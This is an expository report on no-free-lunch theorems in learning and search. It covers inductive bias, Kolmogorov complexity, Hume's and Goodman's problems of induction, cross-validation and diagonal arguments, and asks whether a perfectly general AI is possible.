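# Whether a perfectly general AI is possible: no-free-lunch theorems and structured environments

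## What "perfectly general" could mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that can handle a wide range of tasks, unlike a program that only plays chess or only reads X-rays. Definitions differ on how wide the range must be. A perfectly general AI, the extreme case, would do well at any task. The no-free-lunch theorems, a family of results in machine learning and search theory, are relevant to whether such an AI is possible. Depending on the version, they show that no method beats the others over all possible problems, or that every method fails on some problem that another solves. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, some people have concluded from these theorems that fully general intelligence is impossible and that worries about AGI are therefore overblown.

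An agent that does well everywhere would have to do well in worlds that contradict each other. Suppose it stands before two identical doors and may open one. In one possible world, the left door leads to food and the right door to a pit; in another, the doors are reversed. The agent has seen the same things in both worlds so far, so it must choose the same way in both. If it picks left with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability *p* in the first world and 1 − *p* in the second, and these cannot both be above one half. Greater intelligence doesn't help, because the agent has no evidence about which world it is in. An agent that survives a bad choice can learn from it, but it can then face another pair of doors, and another after that, and each time its past observations may fit either arrangement.

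Whether this matters for AI depends on which of three claims one has in mind. The most ambitious is that some agent is the best in every environment. The two-door example rules this out, because always going left is unbeatable in the first world, always going right is unbeatable in the second, and no single agent can equal both. A weaker claim is that some agent is good in every environment, where "good" means reaching a fixed standard, such as choosing the right door nine times in ten. This fails too, even after setting aside environments that give the same poor reward whatever an agent does, where no agent could have done better. The most modest claim is that some agent is good across the environments that actually occur. The example has no bearing on this claim unless someone shows that both worlds occur in practice and that an agent has no way to tell them apart.

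The no-free-lunch theorems concern whether a system can be the best, or merely good, in every possible environment, while most talk of general AI concerns the environments that actually occur. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for judging AI agents, reproduces a scale of generality by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel. The scale runs from a system that has mastered a single game but cannot transfer the skill to closely related ones, up to a "fully general AI system" that can do all human cognitive tasks. Those are a tiny part of all logically possible tasks. AISafety.info makes a similar distinction in its reply to critics, arguing that no system could perform well in every possible universe, but AGI has to perform well only in ours.

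Falling back on the modest claim makes generality relative to a list of tasks. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) defines a model's generality as its expected performance over a stated distribution of tasks, which is the sum of its scores weighted by the probability of meeting each task. Changing the distribution may therefore change the ranking of models. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) goes further, arguing that no notion of general learning is independent of a task distribution, and that once somebody fixes the distribution, the learning problem "loses any claim to universality". The first part seems right, but the second depends on how much the distribution leaves out. A distribution over chess positions leaves out nearly everything, but another could give some weight to every environment a computer program could generate. An agent that did well on that distribution would not be universal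 in the strict sense, but it would be odd to call it narrow. The useful questions are how broad a distribution can be before no agent does well on it, and whether a distribution within that limit can include the actual world.

### Agents, learners and what they bring with them

An *agent* is a system that receives observations and chooses actions, as a chess program receives the board position and chooses a move. The *environment* is whatever determines the agent's observations and rewards, given its actions. For the chess program, it is the rules and the opponent. A *pure predictor* is an agent whose only actions are predictions, like a forecaster who announces a chance of rain. A *learner* is a rule that maps past data to predictions about unseen data, such as the crude rule that tomorrow will be like today.

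Every learner that predicts anything definite has an *inductive bias*, which is whatever makes it prefer some continuations of the data to others that fit equally well. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give a small, finite example in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Take the whole numbers from 0 to 18, with arithmetic that wraps around so that 18 + 1 is 0. An unknown function sends 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, and the task is to predict where it sends 0.

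The three observations fit f(x) = x, so almost everyone will guess that f(0) = 0. They also fit f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11), because the added product is 0 at each observed point, but this function gives f(0) = 9. About 288 quintillion functions fit the data, and they divide evenly among the 19 possible answers, with about 15 quintillion for each.

One defense of the obvious guess is that it comes from a small family. This arithmetic has only 361 straight lines, against 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less, and a family as large as the second can fit three points by accident. Ebtekar and colleagues reply by constructing another family of exactly 361 members, the cubics that begin x³ − 4x², which includes the rival function. Choosing the family after seeing the data looks like cheating, but nothing in the arithmetic favors either family, and the feeling that one is natural and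 the other contrived comes from the reader. A preference for low-degree polynomials doesn't capture that feeling in general either. It does very badly on the function that rounds every number down to a multiple of ten, which most people would also call simple.

A *prior* is an inductive bias in the form of probabilities, assigned before any data are seen. A gambler who starts out 99% sure that a coin is fair has a prior, and will need a long run of heads to change his mind. Giving every possibility the same probability does not avoid bias, because the predictions depend on which possibilities are treated as equally likely. *The Problem of Induction*, Henderson's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, works through an example of drawing balls from an urn. Suppose the urn contains white and black balls in an unknown proportion, each ball is put back before the next draw, and 90 of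 the first 100 draws are white. A statistician who began by treating every *proportion* as equally likely will put the chance of another white ball at 91/102, or about 0.89. A colleague who began by treating every *sequence of colours* as equally likely will put it at one half, by the same counting as in the example of the 19 numbers, and would still say one half after a hundred white balls in a row.

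Both are meant to be impartial, but they are impartial about different things, and only one of them can learn. Henderson reports that this kind of conflict, where different ways of dividing up the possibilities give inconsistent probabilities, has led to much criticism of the principle of indifference (the rule of treating alternatives as equally likely when one has no reason to favour any). Henderson also reports that philosophers have largely abandoned the search for a prior required by reason alone.

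### Simplicity and surprise

Many attempts to say which biases are good appeal to simplicity, and two further definitions make simplicity precise. Something is *computable* if a computer program can produce it, given unlimited time and memory. The digits of pi are computable, even though they never end, because a short program can keep printing them indefinitely. A list showing whether each program eventually stops is not computable.

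The *Kolmogorov complexity* of an object is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs it, in some fixed programming language. The string "01" repeated a million times has two million digits, but a one-line program prints it, so its complexity is perhaps a few hundred bits. For a record of a million fair coin flips, with 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the shortest program is almost certainly little more than an instruction to print followed by the record itself, so the record's complexity is about a million bits.

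We can make "almost certainly" exact by counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. Shortening one of them by more than 10 bits means finding a program of at most *n* − 11 bits that outputs it. There are at most 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs that short, and each outputs at most one string. So fewer than one string in 1,024 can be shortened this much, whatever the string length or programming language. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2024), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the general bound that at most a fraction 2¹⁻ᵏ of strings can be shortened by *k* bits or more. For the million coin flips, the chance of saving even 0.1% of the length is below 1 in 10³⁰⁰.

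*Log loss* connects prediction to compression. It is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability a predictor gave to what happened, and it is measured in bits. If a forecaster puts the chance of rain at one half and it rains, her log loss is 1 bit. It would have been 2 bits if she had said one quarter, and about 0.0145 bits if she had said 99%. These are the same bits as those in a computer file. Goldblum and colleagues use a standard coding method to turn any predictor that assigns probabilities into a compressor, which stores the data in a file at most two bits longer than the predictor's total log loss. Anyone who has the predictor can recover the data from the file.

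A predictor that soon detects the pattern in "01" repeated a million times therefore needs almost no file at all. On coin flips, always predicting "one half" takes exactly one bit per flip. A reasonably short predictor that did much better on a particular record would amount to a short description of that record, and the counting shows that hardly any record has one. So nearly all possible strings are noise, and requiring a predictor to do well on every string mostly means requiring it to predict noise. This does not show that the world is mostly noise, because counting possible strings gives no information about how often each occurs unless we also assume that they are equally likely. That assumption is the prior of the statistician who could not learn.

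### Hume and Goodman

Long before anyone stated the difficulty for machines, David Hume asked, in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding*, a section of his 1748 *Enquiry*, what entitles us to expect that the bread which nourished us yesterday will nourish us tomorrow. Logic alone does not, because we can suppose without contradiction that the course of nature will change. Experience does not either, because every argument from experience already assumes that the future will resemble the past. Defending that assumption by experience means, in Hume's words, "taking that for granted, which is the very point in question". Henderson presents these two failures as a dilemma for any argument that nature is uniform. Hume held that custom, rather than reasoning, carries us from past to future. *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-induction*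 (2022) describes the no-free-lunch theorem as a radicalized version of this scepticism. Hume found no argument that induction will succeed; under the theorem, careful induction and blind guessing have the same expected success if all possible worlds are equally probable. Wolpert (2021), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, insists that the theorems do not concern this uniform prior alone, so rejecting it may not settle the matter as easily as it seems.

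Nelson Goodman showed that even a firm belief in the uniformity of nature does not settle what to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* explains his example. A thing is "grue" if it is green and somebody examines it before some future time *t*, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far has been both green and grue, so the first one examined after *t* will be green if the first pattern continues and blue if the second does. Goodman argued that the date in its definition does not make "grue" more artificial than "green". The two vocabularies are symmetrical, because someone who grew up with "grue" and its partner "bleen" (blue if examined before *t*, otherwise green) would need a date to define "green". His own solution was that we rightly favour "green" because it is better entrenched, meaning that people have used it in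 far more predictions. This is a plausible account of how people choose, but it gives no reason to expect that later emeralds will be green. The cubic that passes through three points on the line f(x) = x raises the same problem, because it fits those points as well as the line does but gives different values elsewhere. Kolmogorov complexity does not entirely avoid the problem either, since a programming language with "grue" built in would give grue-like rules the shorter programs. Between two ordinary languages, the shortest program lengths differ by at most the length of a translator, which is negligible for a string of a million digits but can determine which rule counts as simplest for three data points.

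### The order of the cases

The theorems for prediction and search come next, since the rest of the subject is largely a response to them. The report then turns to environments built to defeat a given agent, which show that agents can fail even in environments that aren't noise. AIXI, a formal agent designed for all computable environments, shows what is possible in principle when an agent favours the simpler ones. This raises Hume's question again, now about whether experience or evolution can justify that preference.

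The next sections cover evidence from actual data and learners. Real datasets are compressible, and neural networks favour simple answers. The report then covers encrypted streams, because a short program can generate data that no practical learner can predict, so low complexity is not enough. Natural images are the contrasting case. The section on causal structure explains why agents that act need more than predictors do. After that come predictors trained only on artificial data, which test how much a general preference for structure can help a learner that has never seen real data. The report ends with the public dispute between the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis over whether human intelligence is general at all, because readers can then use the earlier cases to ask which of the three claims each of them is defending.

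## The no-free-lunch theorems for prediction and search

*The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces the theorems with an example. On each of three mornings, a bowl of oatmeal is either tasty (T) or not (N). Before each bowl, a learner predicts which it will be, knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A learner needs a prediction for each of seven possible pasts (no bowls yet, T, N, TT, TN, NT and NN), so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible learners. One always predicts T, another predicts that each bowl will match the last, and another predicts that it will differ.

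All 128 learners have the same record over the eight histories. Each makes no errors in one history, one error in each of three histories, two errors in each of another three, and three errors in the remaining one. For any learner, exactly one history produces each pattern of hits and misses. For the pattern hit, miss, hit, the first bowl is the one the learner predicted, the second is the opposite of what it predicted after seeing the first, and the third is the one it predicted after seeing the first two. The eight patterns therefore match the eight histories one to one. The average error rate is (0 + 3 × 1/3 + 3 × 2/3 + 1)/8 = 1/2, the same as for a coin flip.

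This depends on how we score the predictions, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald note that the theorems need not hold for other measures of error. Under log loss, for example, cautious forecasts do better on average when every history counts equally. A forecaster who gives T a probability of one half every morning loses exactly 1 bit per bowl. One who always gives it 90% loses about 1.74 bits per bowl on average over the eight histories, because each wrong forecast adds more loss than a right one saves.

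The same counting works for any function with finitely many inputs and outputs. Ebtekar and colleagues give the general proof, and their example with the numbers from 0 to 18 is one case of it. Suppose there are *n* possible inputs and *k* possible outputs, and the learner has seen the outputs for *m* inputs. Each of the other *n* − *m* inputs could have any of *k* outputs, so kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the data. If we fix the output at one unseen input, *n* − *m* − 1 inputs remain free, which leaves kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ functions, or 1/*k* of those that fit the data. This fraction is the same whichever output we fix. So whatever a learner predicts at that input, and however it used the data, it will be right for one in *k* of the functions that fit.

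### Two theorems about learning

The best-known theorem of this kind allows for chance in the outcomes. Cullen Schaffer published a version in 1994 as a "conservation law for generalization performance", and David Wolpert published his in 1996, crediting the phrase "no free lunch" to the computer scientist David Haussler. Suppose a breakfast bowl can be hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds, each with its own fixed chance of being tasty. The learner sees a sample of bowls, is told whether each is tasty, and must label the kinds missing from the sample. If we average over every way of setting the eight chances, with each varying independently and uniformly from 0 to 1, every learner has an expected error of exactly 1/2 on the missing kinds. This holds for any sample smaller than the number of kinds, however often each kind turns up.

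Wolpert calls this quantity *off-training-set error* because it excludes inputs that the learner has already seen. If those inputs counted, a learner that merely memorised its data would beat one that ignored the data. Learning theorists usually count all inputs, but the theorem mostly doesn't depend on Wolpert's choice to exclude some. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite a bound for inputs described by 40 yes-or-no features, with every combination equally likely. For fewer than a million examples, the two kinds of error differ on average by less than about one part in a million, because the same input rarely comes up twice.

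Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Shai Ben-David, in their 2014 textbook on machine learning, prove a different result, that for every learner there is a task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. Specifically, if the sample size is at most half the number of possible inputs, some task gives the learner an expected error of at least 1/4 over all inputs, while another learner makes no errors. The proof treats every input as equally likely. At least half of the inputs are missing from the sample, and the learner gets half of those wrong on average over all possible labellings, so its average error is at least 1/4. An average can't exceed every number that went into it, so at least one labelling must give an error of 1/4 or more. The learner that makes no errors on this task is the one that always outputs that labelling.

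The proof finds the hard task by averaging over tasks, but the theorem shows only that such a task exists. It doesn't show how common hard tasks are, and it holds even if we reject the uniform distribution. It also shows less than the theorem of Wolpert and Schaffer. The rival learner wins because it has the answer built in, and it would do badly on nearly every other task. The textbook theorem rules out a learner that does well wherever some learner does well. The two-door example in the previous section also ruled out such an agent, but that agent had no data, while here the learner may have seen half of all possible inputs.

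### Search

David Wolpert and William Macready proved the corresponding theorem for search in 1997. A search algorithm looks for a good option, such as a short delivery route, by trying candidates one at a time. *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, by Igel and Toussaint, sets out the assumptions. A function assigns a hidden value to each of finitely many points. The algorithm chooses its next point using only the points and values it has seen, and never tries the same point twice. Its performance can be measured in any way that depends only on the sequence of values found. Under these assumptions, any two algorithms given the same number of queries reach any given level of performance on equally many functions.

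If we are searching for a 1 among three points, each with the value 0 or 1, there are eight possible functions, which we can write as 000, 001, 010 and so on up to 111. Whatever order we query the points in, we find a 1 on the first query for 4 of the 8 functions and within two queries for 6. The two failures are 000 and the function whose only 1 is at the unqueried point. Using the first value to choose the second point doesn't help, because if the first value is 0, four functions remain, and each of the other two points holds a 1 in two of them.

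The equality holds even for algorithms that seem designed to fail. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) compares a hill-descending algorithm, which moves towards lower values, with a hill-ascending one when the goal is to find low values. Across all functions, the hill-ascending algorithm's wins and losses balance when each is weighted by its size.

This equal performance is also poor. According to Igel and Toussaint, finding one of *n* desirable points among *N* takes an average of (*N* + 1)/(*n* + 1) queries when the desirable points could be anywhere. If there is one desirable point among a million, every algorithm needs about half a million queries on average.

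The ban on repeats excludes many real programs. *Simulated annealing*, for example, which sometimes accepts a worse option to escape a dead end, may return to a point it has already tried. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that such revisiting breaks the conditions of the theorem. In the small example, querying the same point three times finds a 1 in only 4 of the 8 functions, while querying three different points finds one in 7. Any algorithm can avoid repeats by keeping a table of past queries, so the advantage of not repeating is small.

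### Which classes of problems give equal results

Much larger advantages appear when some functions are ruled out. Suppose we know that the values never decrease from left to right, which leaves only 000, 001, 011 and 111. Querying the last point first now finds a 1 for three of the four functions, while starting with the first point finds a 1 for only one of them. The advantage comes from a search order that suits the remaining functions, not from any extra information in the queries.

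In 2001, Chris Schumacher, Michael Vose and Darrell Whitley found the exact condition under which a no-free-lunch result holds for a class of functions. A class is *closed under permutation* if shuffling the values of any function in it always gives a function in the class. The class containing 001, 010 and 100 is closed, because moving the 1 always gives another member. The class of non-decreasing functions is not, because shuffling 001 can give 100. Their result, often called the sharpened no-free-lunch theorem, is that when all functions in a class are equally likely, all non-repeating algorithms perform equally well over the class if and only if it is closed under permutation. A point's position then carries no information about its value.

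Few classes meet it. Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, count them by sorting functions according to how often each value occurs. Shuffling the points can turn a function into any other with the same tally of values, and into no function with a different tally. A closed class must therefore contain all the functions with a given tally or none of them. With three points and two values, the number of 1s can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, which gives four groups and 2⁴ − 1 = 15 non-empty closed classes, out of 2⁸ − 1 = 255 non-empty classes in all. With eight points there are 511 closed classes out of about 10⁷⁷, or roughly 4 in 10⁷⁵. (The paper prints a far smaller fraction for this case, which does not follow from its own formula.)

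The count treats every class of functions as equally likely to be the one we care about, so it doesn't show that the theorem almost never applies in practice. People object to the same sort of assumption in the original theorem, and Igel and Toussaint ask what happens if the rare closed classes are the ones that matter in practice. Their answer, which is more convincing than the count, is that in most real problems some points are neighbours and the value cannot jump by an arbitrary amount between them, as with the temperature along a road. A closed class would contain every rearrangement of its most variable function, including one that puts the hottest place next to the coldest. Any limit on the change between neighbours that is smaller than the full range of values excludes that rearrangement, so a class with such a limit is not closed. A limit on the number of local minima (points lower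 than all their neighbours) has the same effect if it is below the largest number that shuffling could produce.

Igel and Toussaint also extend the theorem to functions that are not equally likely. All algorithms then perform equally if and only if any two functions that take the same values the same number of times have the same probability. A randomly chosen distribution meets this condition with probability zero. When the condition fails, at least one algorithm has an advantage, but the advantage may be tiny, so Igel and Toussaint describe the result as a possible "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

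A preference for simple functions is one way to break the equality without naming a particular kind of problem. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) finds a small advantage under a distribution that gives more weight to functions with shorter programs. A rough calculation suggests why the advantage should be small. There are *N* functions that have a single 1 among *N* points. A program for one of them needs some fixed number of bits, *c*, to describe the general pattern, and about log₂ *N* bits to specify where the 1 is. If each function has weight 2 to the minus its program length, each of these gets at least about 2⁻ᶜ/*N*, so together they have a weight of at least about 2⁻ᶜ, however large *N* becomes. Most positions have no shorter description, so the weight is spread over them almost evenly, and the searcher must try a number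 of points proportional to *N* to find the 1, even though all of these functions are simple in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity.

*No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) concludes that, except in a few extreme cases, no-free-lunch theorems do not hold for functions defined on the real numbers. This has limited practical importance because digital computers work with finitely many points. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) finds that, on finite problems, groups of algorithms differ in efficiency on restricted sets of binary functions. It presents this as a challenge to the theorem's universality, but the sharpened theorem predicts such differences for any class of functions that is not closed under permutation. These tests can show how large the differences are, but they cannot provide evidence against the theorem.

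### Are all algorithms equivalent?

In the 1990s Wolpert summed up his results in the phrase "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". He added that he was not claiming this about real-world practice, but the phrase spread more widely than the qualification. The average rests on the assumption that any observation is equally possible at any point, which *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) calls "misguided", and absurd when applied to real situations.

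Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that the uniform distribution not only describes the world badly but already contains the theorems' conclusion. Anyone who adopts it is like the statistician in the previous section who could learn nothing from the urn. Under this distribution there is nothing to learn, so every learner does equally well.

They make this precise with *empirical risk minimization*, perhaps the most standard method in machine learning, which picks the rule with the fewest errors on the data from a list of candidates. Its perverse counterpart picks the rule with the *most* errors. For a list of size |F| and *n* independent examples from a single source, the standard method's expected error is at most √(ln |F| / (2*n*)) above that of the best rule on the list, and the perverse method's is at most the same amount below that of the worst. With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this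 margin is about 0.019. These bounds hold for any source of data, and so also under Wolpert's uniform distribution, where both methods are supposed to have an error of 1/2.

Under the uniform distribution, the best and the worst rule on the list must both have an expected error within about 0.019 of one half. This resolves the apparent contradiction, which arises at least where inputs rarely repeat and the two ways of counting errors agree. No other list of that size could do better, because there is no pattern for any rule to capture. Sterkenburg and Grünwald draw a similar conclusion without assuming the uniform distribution. For some data sources, the perverse method beats a coin flip and the standard method doesn't, but then every rule on the list is close to useless and the perverse method's advantage is tiny.

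In some settings, methods are also not equivalent. Sterkenburg and Grünwald report theorems by the philosopher Gordon Belot about computable methods for predicting infinite sequences of 0s and 1s. For several definitions of success, every method has another that succeeds in all the same cases and in some others, so some methods are strictly better than others but none is best.

Wolpert's reply is that his critics have misread what the uniform distribution is for. In his later papers he calls it a tool for comparing algorithms, and denies that he ever took it to describe the universe or our ignorance of it. What he regards as fundamental is a formula for the performance of a search algorithm. The probability that an algorithm reaches a given level of performance is

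Σ P(*f*) D(*f*),

where the sum runs over all functions *f*. P(*f*) is the probability that the world presents *f*, and D(*f*) is the probability that the algorithm reaches that level on *f*. All the facts about the world are in P and all the facts about the algorithm are in D, so performance depends on how well the two line up.

In the three-point example, for the algorithm that queries the last point first and for success at the first query, D is 1 for 001, 011, 101 and 111 and 0 for the other four functions. If P is uniform, the sum is 4/8. If P is spread evenly over the non-decreasing functions, it is 3/4. But if P is spread evenly over the non-*increasing* functions, 000, 100, 110 and 111, the sum falls to 1/4. That class isn't closed under permutation either. So somebody who knows only that the real distribution is non-uniform cannot tell whether to start from the left or the right,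 and this seems to be Wolpert's strongest point. Critics who observe that the real world has structure need to say which structure before they have given a reason to use one algorithm rather than another.

He goes further and describes a version that averages over all possible distributions P, instead of all functions, as the "main message" of the theorems. If one algorithm beats another under some distributions, it must lose correspondingly under the rest. This adds less than it seems to, because averaging over distributions leads back to the uniform distribution over functions. Suppose there are only two functions, one with probability *q* and the other with 1 − *q*. If *q* ranges uniformly from 0 to 1, each function has an average probability of one half. The same symmetry holds for any number of functions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald object that their original worry applies again to the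 average over distributions, and they seem right. They also ask what a probability distribution over learning situations would be. If it represents someone's beliefs, it needs a justification like any other belief, and if it represents a physical chance, they see no reason to think the universe has one.

The theorems establish that, without an assumption about which worlds are possible or likely, no proof can show that one algorithm has a lower expected error than another on unseen inputs in every possible world. They do not establish that learning algorithms are equally good, because that depends on how the cases are weighted, and nobody has defended weighting them equally. Wolpert accepts that one algorithm can have other kinds of advantage over another. Suppose algorithm A has an error 0.7 lower than B's on one function, and B has an error 0.1 lower than A's on each of seven others. Their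 averages are equal, but only A ever wins by a wide margin. In 2020 Wolpert speculated that asymmetries like this might eventually explain why some popular methods deserve their popularity. In 2021 he added that, under the most conventional versions of Bayesian decision theory, such asymmetries give no reason to prefer one algorithm over another.

### Cross-validation and its opposite

The argument is most striking when applied to *cross-validation*, a standard way to choose between learning algorithms. It trains each candidate on part of the data, tests it on the rest, and keeps the one that does best. Wolpert treats this as a formal counterpart of the scientific method, in which scientists judge theories by how well they predict later experiments. *Anti-cross-validation* keeps the candidate that does worst. Both procedures turn data into predictions, so both are learning algorithms, and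 by Wolpert's theorem anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as it loses to it. He concludes that preferring cross-validation requires an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down. He observes that scientists argue about whether to prefer smooth functions or short programs, but not about whether to prefer cross-validation.

In one of Wolpert's examples, cross-validation and anti-cross-validation each choose between two rules. The majority rule gives every new input the most common label in the data, and the anti-majority rule gives it the other label. Suppose the data consist of twenty inputs, all with label 1. Cross-validation picks the majority rule and predicts 1 for every new input, while anti-cross-validation picks the anti-majority rule and predicts 0. Cross-validation is always right if the true function is 1 at every input, and anti-cross-validation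 is always right if the function is 1 on those twenty inputs and 0 on all others. More generally, the two make opposite predictions at every unseen input, so flipping all the unseen labels swaps their scores. So for every function on which cross-validation does better, it does worse by the same amount on another function that also fits the data perfectly.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald find it misleading to conclude that cross-validation has no more justification than its opposite, anti-cross-validation. They give a guarantee for a simplified version of cross-validation, which trains *m* candidates on the first half of *n* examples and compares them on the second half. Its expected error is at most √(ln *m* / *n*) above that of the best candidate. With 100 candidates and 10,000 examples, that is about 0.021. By the same reasoning, anti-cross-validation has an expected error close to that of the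 worst candidate. It can therefore do better than cross-validation only when the candidates differ so little that the choice between them hardly matters.

This can be true even though the flipped function fits the data just as well, because the guarantee fixes the function and describes what happens over all the samples that one might draw. Suppose there are a million inputs, equally likely, and the function is 1 at only twenty of them. The chance that twenty independent draws all land on those is about 1 in 10⁹⁴, so someone who uses cross-validation will almost never draw a sample that misleading. Wolpert instead fixes the sample, since that is what the scientist has, and asks which functions might have produced it. He calls guarantees that fix the function "backwards", because they take the function as given when nobody knows it. He is right that one can't infer "it has probably not gone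 wrong here" from "this procedure rarely goes wrong" without some probabilities for the functions.

This is an old disagreement between schools of statistics, as Wolpert acknowledges, and the no-free-lunch theorems do not settle it. But for someone who has to choose a procedure before seeing the data, Sterkenburg and Grünwald's guarantee is a good reason to choose cross-validation. Its one substantial assumption is that the examples are independent draws from a single source that will also supply the future cases. They grant that this is a bias of a sort, and it is close to the assumption that Hume said no argument could establish.

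### Learners that need a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue more broadly that the theorems concern only *data-only* algorithms, which take in data and produce a conclusion, like the 128 learners in the breakfast example. A *model-dependent* algorithm also takes in a *model*, which is a set of candidate hypotheses or a prior over them, supplied separately by the user. Empirical risk minimization needs a list of rules to choose from, and Bayesian learning needs a prior. Whether such a method suits the world can't be judged until it has a model. It is sensible to require that the method do about as well as possible with whatever model it receives, and the guarantees show that the standard methods do so while their perverse counterparts do not.

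*Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, 2024) examines how far the mathematics can guide the choice of model. The usual measure of a model's complexity, its *VC dimension*, is the size of the largest set of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way. A model with a low VC dimension can't fit every possible dataset, so a good fit is evidence that it will also fit new data, and the learner needs fewer examples to get close to the best hypothesis in the model. This favours simple models, but even the best hypothesis in a simple model may predict very badly, and these guarantees don't rule that out. A user who has reason to think the truth is complicated should choose a richer model and accept a weaker guarantee.

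The division between method and model does not fit every learner. Sterkenburg and Grünwald are unsure whether it fits the nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new case by copying the most similar cases in the data, and they regard it as especially contentious for deep neural networks. A large network typically has an enormous number of settings that fit its training data perfectly, and the training procedure favours some of these over others, so part of the bias is in the method. They also do not claim to have answered Hume. A user who is asked to defend a model will appeal to earlier inferences that depended on models of their own, and the original problem of induction eventually returns.

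The distinction helps a general AI less than it helps a statistician. A statistician can inspect a problem and choose a suitable model, but a general agent would have to find its own models for problems its designers never saw, using its data and whatever they built into it. Once the design is fixed, the whole system, including the part that chooses models, is again a rule from data to conclusions. The textbook theorem therefore applies to it, so there is some task on which it fails and another learner succeeds. This is true even if the system learns from past problems which models to choose, because the same counting argument applies to sequences of problems.

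## Environments built to defeat a given agent

The textbook theorem averages over all possible labellings to show that a hard task exists. A more direct method works against any predictor that a computer can run, without averaging or probabilities. We give the predictor the data so far, see which bit it predicts next, and make the next bit the opposite.

A majority predictor guesses whichever of 0 and 1 has come up more often, and 0 on a tie. An environment can defeat it by always producing the opposite bit. The predictor starts with a tie and guesses 0, so the first bit is 1. Now 1 is ahead and it guesses 1, so the second bit is 0. That restores the tie, and the cycle repeats. The result is 10101010…, which a rule that starts with 1 and then guesses the opposite of the last bit would predict without error.

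Most labellings are noise, so an average over all of them mostly reflects performance on noise. This sequence is about as regular as a sequence can be, yet the majority rule fails on it completely while a trivial rival succeeds. The real world's structure is therefore not enough to answer the argument.

### No cleverest learning machine

The philosopher Hilary Putnam used this kind of construction, called a *diagonal argument*, in 1963 against Rudolf Carnap's attempt to find a formula for how strongly evidence confirms a hypothesis. Sterkenburg (2018) reconstructs the dispute in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*. Putnam required the formula to eventually detect any pattern that a computer could generate, because our actual inductive methods would. He also required that a computer be able to evaluate the formula, since otherwise it would hardly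 count as a method. No formula can meet both requirements, because if a computer can evaluate the formula, a computer can also generate a sequence that contradicts its every prediction.

Carnap replied that a formula need not detect every computable pattern. One of Putnam's examples was a sequence that is red at exactly the prime-numbered positions, and Carnap said that no physicist would take such a law seriously. He proposed considering only laws "of finite span", where each symbol depends on a fixed number of the symbols just before it. The majority rule still fails under this restriction, because the alternating sequence follows a law of finite span. Some other predictors succeed. For example, a program can try all the rules of span one, then span two, and so on, and it will eventually find any deterministic law of finite span. The sequence that defeats this program has no finite span.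 Carnap's reply therefore works, but it replaces the claim to be good at everything with a claim about a chosen class of sequences.

Putnam himself suggested accepting the first proposed hypothesis that fits the data so far. This method finds the true hypothesis if somebody eventually proposes it. Sterkenburg answers that any specific version of the method can be defeated in the same way as Carnap's formula, which seems right. Once we fix a program that proposes the hypotheses, the whole procedure is a computable predictor, so we can build an environment that always does the opposite of what it predicts.

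Belot's finding that for every method there is a strictly better one also goes back to Putnam. One way to build the better method is to pair the old one with a rule for predicting the sequence that defeated it, and to switch between the two after each error. If either would eventually stop making errors, so will the pair. But the pair is also a computable predictor, so another sequence defeats it.

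A forecaster can at least do almost as well as the best forecaster on a fixed list. Sterkenburg (2026) gives the standard argument in *Solomonoff Induction*. Suppose the list has a hundred forecasters with equal starting weights. We predict each bit with the weighted average of their probabilities, then multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability it gave to the bit that occurred, and rescale the weights. This average gives any whole sequence at least one hundredth of the probability that any single forecaster gives it. Its total log loss on any sequence, however long, is therefore at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, more than that of the best forecaster on the list.

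We can still defeat the average by always choosing a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. It then loses at least 1,000 bits in 1,000 steps. But each of the hundred forecasters must lose at least 993 bits, and always predicting "one half" would lose 1,000, so none of them does much better than guessing. A program that generates the defeating sequence would do much better, but it wasn't one of the hundred. Adding it gives a new average, which a new sequence defeats, so no computable average can include every computable forecaster.

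### How common is failure?

Belot (2020), in *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, tries to describe how common failure is for any given predictor without assigning probabilities to sequences. A predictor *learns* a sequence if it makes only finitely many errors on it. After the last error, its predictions are all correct, so the finite string up to that point determines the rest of the sequence. Finite strings can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, so the sequences a predictor learns can be numbered too. There are too many infinite sequences to number this way, so every predictor fails on a larger infinity of sequences than it learns.

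Most of those sequences are uncomputable, meaning that no program could generate them, and Sterkenburg notes that it is hard to evaluate whether nature ever produces such a sequence. If we count only computable sequences, the difference in size disappears, because each computable predictor learns a countably infinite set of them and fails on another countably infinite set.

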